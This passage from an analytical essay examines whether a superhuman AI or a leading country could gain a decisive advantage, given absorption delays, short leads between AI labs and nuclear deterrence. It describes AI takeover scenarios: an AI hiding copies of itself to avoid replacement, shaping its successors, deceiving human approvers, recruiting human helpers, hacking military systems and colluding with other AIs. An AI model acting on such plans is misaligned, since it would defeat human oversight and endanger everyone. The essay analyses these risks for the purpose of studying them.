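Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory, though nobody can test this in advance. Working this way would require a discovery that needs almost no production, whereas the Manhattan Project needed a great deal.

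In early 2026, hiring by AI was still hardly serious. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a website where an AI offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign in public. The Decoder thought the platform was probably a gimmick.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. "Self-sufficient AI" is Cotra's term for AI systems that could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. They agree that before then, people wearing cameras and earpieces could do the physical work on an AI's instructions. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to be present at every mine and in every crawl space to do the small share of tasks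 that robots cannot.

Lee's objection is a good one if the AI has to replace the whole economy, but an AI with one project would need far fewer people, because it could buy copper from a mine without knowing who works there. Lee also hopes that people would refuse to work on such terms. The bomb project's workers accepted similar terms, but they were working for their own government in a war, and people who knew that their employer was an AI might be more reluctant.

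### When the other side's failure to understand helps

Mendel lost out when biologists failed to see what his results meant. In a conflict, though, a premature discovery helps the discoverer, because an enemy who doesn't understand it cannot defend against it, copy it or recognise that anyone has used it.

The value of Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War depended largely on the Germans not knowing about it. The German navy suspected more than once that something was wrong, but it investigated, decided that the cipher was sound and blamed spies or Allied radar. If it had understood, it could have changed its machines and procedures, and much of the value of the discovery would have been lost. To keep the secret, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy they had located from a decoded message, so that its crew would see the plane and the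 Germans would have another explanation for the attack that followed.

The Germans could easily have understood the truth if someone had told them. Yudkowsky's case is more extreme, because his loser can see the winning strategy and still not know why it works. He thinks this would not happen in a simple game like tic-tac-toe, where a person can work out every possibility. Chess lies somewhere between these cases. According to Understanding AI, in 2023 the program Stockfish had a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2839. By the standard formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games, although the two rating lists are not strictly comparable. He would know all the rules and see every move, but a government in conflict with a superhuman AI might not know all the rules, because some would be laws of nature or facts about human psychology that only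 the AI had discovered.

People can, however, defend themselves against things they do not understand. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to make travellers from plague areas wait outside for a month, though nobody there knew about bacteria. Doctors could likewise use aspirin without knowing how it worked. A government that could not tell what an AI had built could still cut off its electricity or bomb the building.

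Using a discovery also reveals something about it. Within days of the attack on Hiroshima, the physicist Yoshio Nishina had inspected the ruins and told the Japanese government that the weapon was an atomic bomb. This did not protect Nagasaki, because Japan had neither a bomb of its own nor a defence against one. But it suggests that experts may quickly work out what a new weapon is, at least if they already know the physics behind it. If they don't, it could take them much longer.

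A threat works only if the other side believes it, so an AI that wanted a government to surrender, rather than to defeat it outright, could not keep its weapon secret. The government would have to believe in what the weapon could do, but a demonstration could convince it without any explanation of how the weapon worked.

### Reach and visibility

In 2026 several developers reported that their agents had taken real-world actions nobody had authorised. An AI therefore does not need to be superhuman to act without agreement, but any AI can act only through the machines, money and people it has access to. It cannot use a discovery in chemistry until it controls a laboratory or can pay one. The companies that run an AI can also record everything it writes, a disadvantage no human conspirator has.

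Large projects are hard to hide. The Manhattan Project's site at Oak Ridge took up about 240 square kilometres of farmland, and residents who didn't know its purpose joked that a great deal went into the plants and nothing ever came out. Concealment can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. Soviet intelligence also had sources inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, so Stalin already knew about it when most Americans found out.

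An AI would need fewer insiders who could betray it. But outsiders can stop a project without knowing its purpose, and a modern project would leave traces in satellite images, electricity use and orders for unusual equipment.

How visible a project is depends heavily on the discovery. The atomic bomb needed huge plants because less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and chemical methods can hardly separate it from the rest. A new algorithm needs no plant. The discoveries an AI could use unnoticed would therefore tend to be those that need little physical production, and these would also take effect fastest.

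The physical steps would still take time even if nobody objected. The Manhattan Project had nearly unlimited money and the highest priority in a country at war, but the last pieces of uranium for its uranium bomb didn't arrive until late July 1945, though the rest of the bomb had been ready since early May.

Long projects also give other people more time to notice them. Suppose outsiders have a 5 percent chance each month of finding out about an AI's project. If the project takes six months, they have about a 26 percent chance of finding out before it ends. If it takes 24 months, like the chain of factories and instruments for the heat-resistant material, the chance is about 71 percent.

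## What absorption limits mean for a decisive strategic advantage

A long project gives outsiders time to find out about it, but its owner does not necessarily lose an advantage over rivals because of a delay. Rivals who want the same technology also have to run the tests and build the factories.

### Why a delay need not close a gap

Suppose two countries each have a superhuman AI, and the leader's AI makes a discovery four months before the rival's AI does. (These numbers are invented.) If each country then needs 18 months to absorb the discovery, the leader has to wait 18 months to deploy it but still does so four months before the rival.

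The gap at deployment is

gap = lead + (rival's absorption time − leader's absorption time)

An absorption limit reduces the leader's advantage only if it delays the leader more than the rival. If both take equally long to absorb a discovery, the delays cancel, however long they are.

| Invented case | Leader deploys | Rival deploys | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both need 18 months | Month 18 | Month 22 | 4 |
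| Rival saves 3 months by learning from the leader's tests | Month 18 | Month 19 | 1 |
| Rival has fewer factories and needs 24 months | Month 18 | Month 28 | 10 |
| Leader spends 5 extra months on safety tests | Month 23 | Month 22 | −1 |

A rival that can see which of the leader's tests failed can skip them, and a longer delay gives it more to learn from. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead, and the rival saves one month for every six the leader spends absorbing a result. The lead then shrinks to three months if absorption takes 6 months, to one month if it takes 18, and to nothing if it takes 24. Absorption limits can therefore shrink a lead by giving rivals more to copy, but a leader that kept its tests secret would lose much less.

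The leader's advantage is decisive, in Bostrom's sense of being enough for world domination, only if its lead is longer than the time it needs to win. A four-month lead is enough if winning takes two months, but not if it takes two years. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It didn't try to conquer the world in those four years, and it would have struggled to, because it produced bombs slowly. By official figures, it had nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948.

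A four-month lead might matter much more if technology advanced faster. At ten times the present pace, it would be equivalent to a 40-month lead today. Armies have often had leads of that size without conquering anyone, but the gap would still be substantial.

### An AI acting for itself

An AI that turned against humanity would be racing the people who could stop it, even if no rival was about to deploy the same discovery. If it needed 18 months to build what its plan required, people would have that long to find out and switch it off, so a delay would reduce its chances of success.

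Slow institutions would benefit most from such a delay. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, because people and institutions would not speed up with it. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI that had to wait for cells to grow would lose much of its speed advantage over such an agency.

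Time helps only if people know there is something to stop. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts people could act on them in time. He compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to succeed together. In his scenario, there are scattered incidents, but most AIs behave well while they wait for an opportunity, and companies keep installing them because they are profitable.

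The delay might help the AI, because it could wait while people built much of what it needed. A secret factory would look suspicious, but companies buying robots and building data centres for ordinary business reasons would alarm few people. How much warning the delay gives therefore depends on whether the AI has to do anything unusual during it.

Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because its developer might replace it. Epoch AI lists five main versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI released between August 2025 and April 2026. An AI whose plan took 18 months would have to hide copies of itself or get several generations of successors to continue the plan. It might be able to influence its successors if it helped train them, since AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones.

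### A state or company using an AI

Before a state can use a discovery made by its AI, its officials must trust the result enough to fund it, and its soldiers must learn to use it. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But Germany had grouped its tanks into armoured divisions and given them radios, and it defeated France in six weeks. Similarly, a state with a slightly worse AI but quicker institutions might deploy a discovery first.

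The state also has to decide how much of its lead to give up for the sake of caution. In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued that democracies could slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied "the larger, the better". A better answer would require knowing both sides' absorption times and how long it takes to win, and nobody has measured these.

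World domination would be harder for a company than for a state, because a company has no army and has to obey its government. It could overcome these limits if its AI took over much of the government's work. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a small group might stage a coup by having obedient AIs run the government and the wider economy. The group would then have a state's resources, and it could adopt discoveries faster than an ordinary government because it would have fewer people to persuade.

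### Several AIs of similar ability

If several AIs were about equally capable, none would have much of a lead. They would also quickly understand one another's results. People might need years to understand a superhuman AI's design, but another superhuman AI that obtained the device could take it apart and work out how it worked, perhaps in days. It would still have to build its own, so the advantage would probably go to whoever had the most factories.

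Competition would also tempt each side to skip tests. A country one month behind could get a month ahead by dropping a two-month safety trial. Rivals might therefore deploy discoveries sooner than a single leader would, and with more accidents.

In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argues that no single AI would dominate, because expert knowledge doesn't carry over from one field to another. Knowing a lot about French literature does not help an AI design rockets, so he expects the best rocket-designing AI to come from rocket companies or their partners. Since Lee wrote this in late 2023, general-purpose models have improved in many fields at once, which counts against his picture of a separate expert AI for each industry. But rocket companies still know a great deal that they have never published.

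Competition between AIs protects people only as long as the AIs remain competitors. Karnofsky replies to the balance-of-power objection that, if AIs had different goals from people and cooperated with one another, the outcome would depend on how many AIs there were and what they controlled compared with humanity. Evidence that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes is a reason to take this seriously, but it doesn't show that the models share goals.

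### How long leads have lasted

The best evidence on the length of leads compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The lag was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

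These figures are probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them to the public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their best models.

Other estimates are mostly longer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. AISI, the British AI Security Institute, found that the best open model in June was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months.

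Reports differ on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that Chinese models performed only about 3 percent worse than American ones, the smallest gap on record. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to copy. The two reports do not necessarily conflict, since a small difference in scores can represent many months of work. The four-month gap that Epoch AI measured was 8 points on an index where the best models scored a little under 160, or about 5 percent.

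The leading companies' models are closer to each other than to the open models. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 a week later. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the scores.

A lead of four to nine months is short compared with many absorption times. The invented heat-resistant material took 24 months to reach its first batch, even with a superhuman designer. By then, a rival six months behind would long since have had an AI as good as the one that made the discovery. The rival might not have found the same material, since there would be many possible discoveries, but it would have had plenty of time to find something comparable.

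All these leads are between systems that are not superhuman. They would be a poor guide if an AI that was slightly ahead could use its lead to get further ahead.

### Whether a lead could grow

Forethought examines how this might happen to a whole country. Today a country's growth rate doesn't depend much on its size, so if two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Once machines do all the work, as in an industrial explosion, growth might speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought represents this with the formula

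*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. A country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

As an invented example, let *k* be 0.01 and let two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.3, a ratio of three to one. After 45 years they are 20 and 1.8, a ratio of eleven to one. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it must break down before then. While the formula holds, a modest lead becomes an enormous one without either country attacking the other.

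The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow the United States. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent.

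No country is self-sufficient, especially in advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought imagines that it might temporarily reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If the economy were doubling every year, though, the leader could return to its earlier output in under two years.

Forethought considers the strongest objection to be that rivals could copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph in the announcement made similar systems much easier for others to build. Buyers can also take robots and chips apart to see how they work. The leader would also want to use foreign factories and workers, since most factories and workers are abroad. In Forethought's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots with German machines, and the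 robots end up in Germany.

Absorption limits are therefore one reason discoveries would spread. A leader that couldn't make everything quickly at home would have to choose between speed and secrecy. Suppose the leader in the earlier example kept the whole project at home and needed 30 months instead of 18. The rival, using factories around the world, would still deploy in month 22, eight months before the leader.

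Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would lose sales, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. Forethought thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output, would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

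A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would soon stop, because once AI systems did all the research, no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. The reader thinks that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument about leaks is good for research secrets but weaker for products, because a rival's AI can study any robot the leader sells abroad.

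The lead might also grow within AI research, if better AI made it faster to develop still better AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers' work can replace computing power. In the paper's basic model, it can replace a good deal, so millions of AI researchers could keep improving AI with the chips they had. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments must grow with the leading AI models, it can replace hardly any. Data from four companies over a decade are not enough to determine which model is right.

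If computing power is the bottleneck, a leader can pull away only by getting more chips, which takes time and is hard to hide. So far even a very large advantage in chips has not produced a long lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Copying is probably part of the explanation, since Chinese companies learn from American models.

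The philosopher David Thorstad gives broader reasons for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He points to bottlenecks and to ideas getting harder to find, and he argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady growth in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a program's rating. If that pattern held, an AI with 1,000 times its rival's computing power would have only the advantage that about ten doublings bring.

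Ten doublings may still be enough for a decisive advantage. If each doubling added 60 points to a chess program's rating, the stronger program would be 600 points ahead and would score about 97 percent against the weaker one. Thorstad's argument is good evidence that a lead would not grow ever faster, but much weaker evidence that the leader could not win.

The economist Robin Hanson argued from history in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008. Farming and industry both greatly sped up growth, and their pioneers gained a great deal, but others copied or traded with them, and no village or company took over the world. Hanson expected AI to improve in the same way, through many contributions from many groups, and doubted that one small project could suddenly overtake everyone else combined. The short leads of 2026 fit this view, although only a few companies can now afford to train the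 leading models. The history of countries is less reassuring, since Britain industrialised first and by 1920 its empire covered about a quarter of the world's land.

Thorstad and Hanson both doubt that a lead would keep growing. A steady lead of a few months could still be decisive if the leader could win within that time, and it might do so without discovering anything.

### Winning with existing knowledge

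Karnofsky assumes in Cold Takes that each AI is no more capable than a skilled person working remotely. In his argument, the danger comes from how many AIs there could be. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He uses Ajeya Cotra's estimates of both amounts to calculate that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to rent more computers.

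He then supposes that these AIs cooperate against humanity. They could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, and they could break into computer systems until they could disable or control most military equipment. None of this requires a new scientific discovery, so limits on people's ability to understand or accept one would not protect humanity.

Other absorption limits would still apply. The AIs would need buildings, electricity and chips, and hundreds of millions of AIs working remotely would not have enough people and robots to carry out their plans. Karnofsky replies that companies would by then have connected AI systems to much of the economy, including robots and weapons. If so, the AIs would need to build much less.

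Luuk's paper also has a place for this possibility. He describes a "disaster waiting to happen", in which the dangerous system already exists and only a few permissions stand between it and an attacker who knows enough to use it. What matters then is how much control the attacker can get, meaning which actions it is able and allowed to take. Luuk represents an agent's ability to affect the world as

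*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented values of 0.5 for intelligence, 1 for knowledge and 0.1 for control, the sum is 0.25. Doubling intelligence raises it to 0.3, and doubling control raises it to 0.5. Luuk chose the formula to express his view that control matters most, so it can't be evidence for that view, but it does show which kind of protection would be left if the knowledge were already available.

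That protection consists mainly of permissions that take time to obtain, such as a second person's approval. When Luuk added ten such delays to his simulation of digital research, the stronger researcher's speed-up fell from 8.6 to 2.8. That researcher wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval took up a larger share of its time. The delays work only if the AI cannot bypass them by exploiting a flaw in the system or deceiving the approvers. The simulation also leaves out competition, which would give companies a reason to remove the delays.

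The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a partial precedent for conquest with existing technology. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has used this and similar conquests to argue that a small group with a moderate advantage can take over a much larger society. The Spaniards had no new inventions to absorb, since steel, horses and guns were ordinary equipment in Europe. But they had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting. An AI would start inside our own society, without any equipment that its opponents lacked.

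"Existing knowledge" may also include less than it seems to. Lee draws on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners fail because useful economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people. An AI that had read everything in print would still not know how a particular army maintains its radar or which supplier can deliver on time. It would learn these things if companies and armies used it for such work, which they have strong reasons to do.

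### Nuclear deterrence

Even a leader that could win a conventional war quickly might not be able to defeat a country with nuclear weapons. A country whose nuclear weapons survive an attack can destroy the attacker's cities even after losing every battle. Britain has kept at least one submarine armed with nuclear missiles at sea since 1969 for this reason. To have a decisive advantage, the leader would have to find and disable almost all such weapons at once.

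Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives, with enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The leader also could not test the whole attack without starting the war. It could run simulations and test a new submarine detector on its own submarines, but it would have to trust that the rival's submarines behaved the same way.

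A superhuman AI might weaken deterrence in other ways, for example by interfering with the rival's communications to block launch orders. Nuclear states have prepared for that too. Britain's prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

Deterrence is less useful against a country that only grows. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis and describes outgrowing the world as a route to dominance that breaks no international rules. A government would be unlikely to start a nuclear war because a rival's economy had doubled. By the time that economy was a hundred times larger, the rival might have defences that made the threat of nuclear war useless.

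Threatened states might therefore act earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival about to achieve dominance through AI would sabotage its projects, by hacking them or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. They think this threat could deter any state from seeking dominance. Under such a threat, a long absorption time hurts the leader even if the gap stays the same, because its factories and data centres would be exposed to attack for all 18 months. The threat works only if the threatened state can tell what the leader is doing and is willing to risk war over it.

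A nuclear threat is harder to make against an AI acting for itself. The AI would have no cities to lose, and its copies might be running in data centres in the country making the threat. It would still need electricity and chip factories, so a nuclear war could hurt it badly, at least until robots could rebuild what the war destroyed. Deterrence could also protect the AI. Karnofsky suggests that AIs with a base of their own might acquire enough destructive power that people would hesitate to attack the base, as they do with many small countries today. If the AIs reached that point early, they could carry out the slow steps of absorption in the open.
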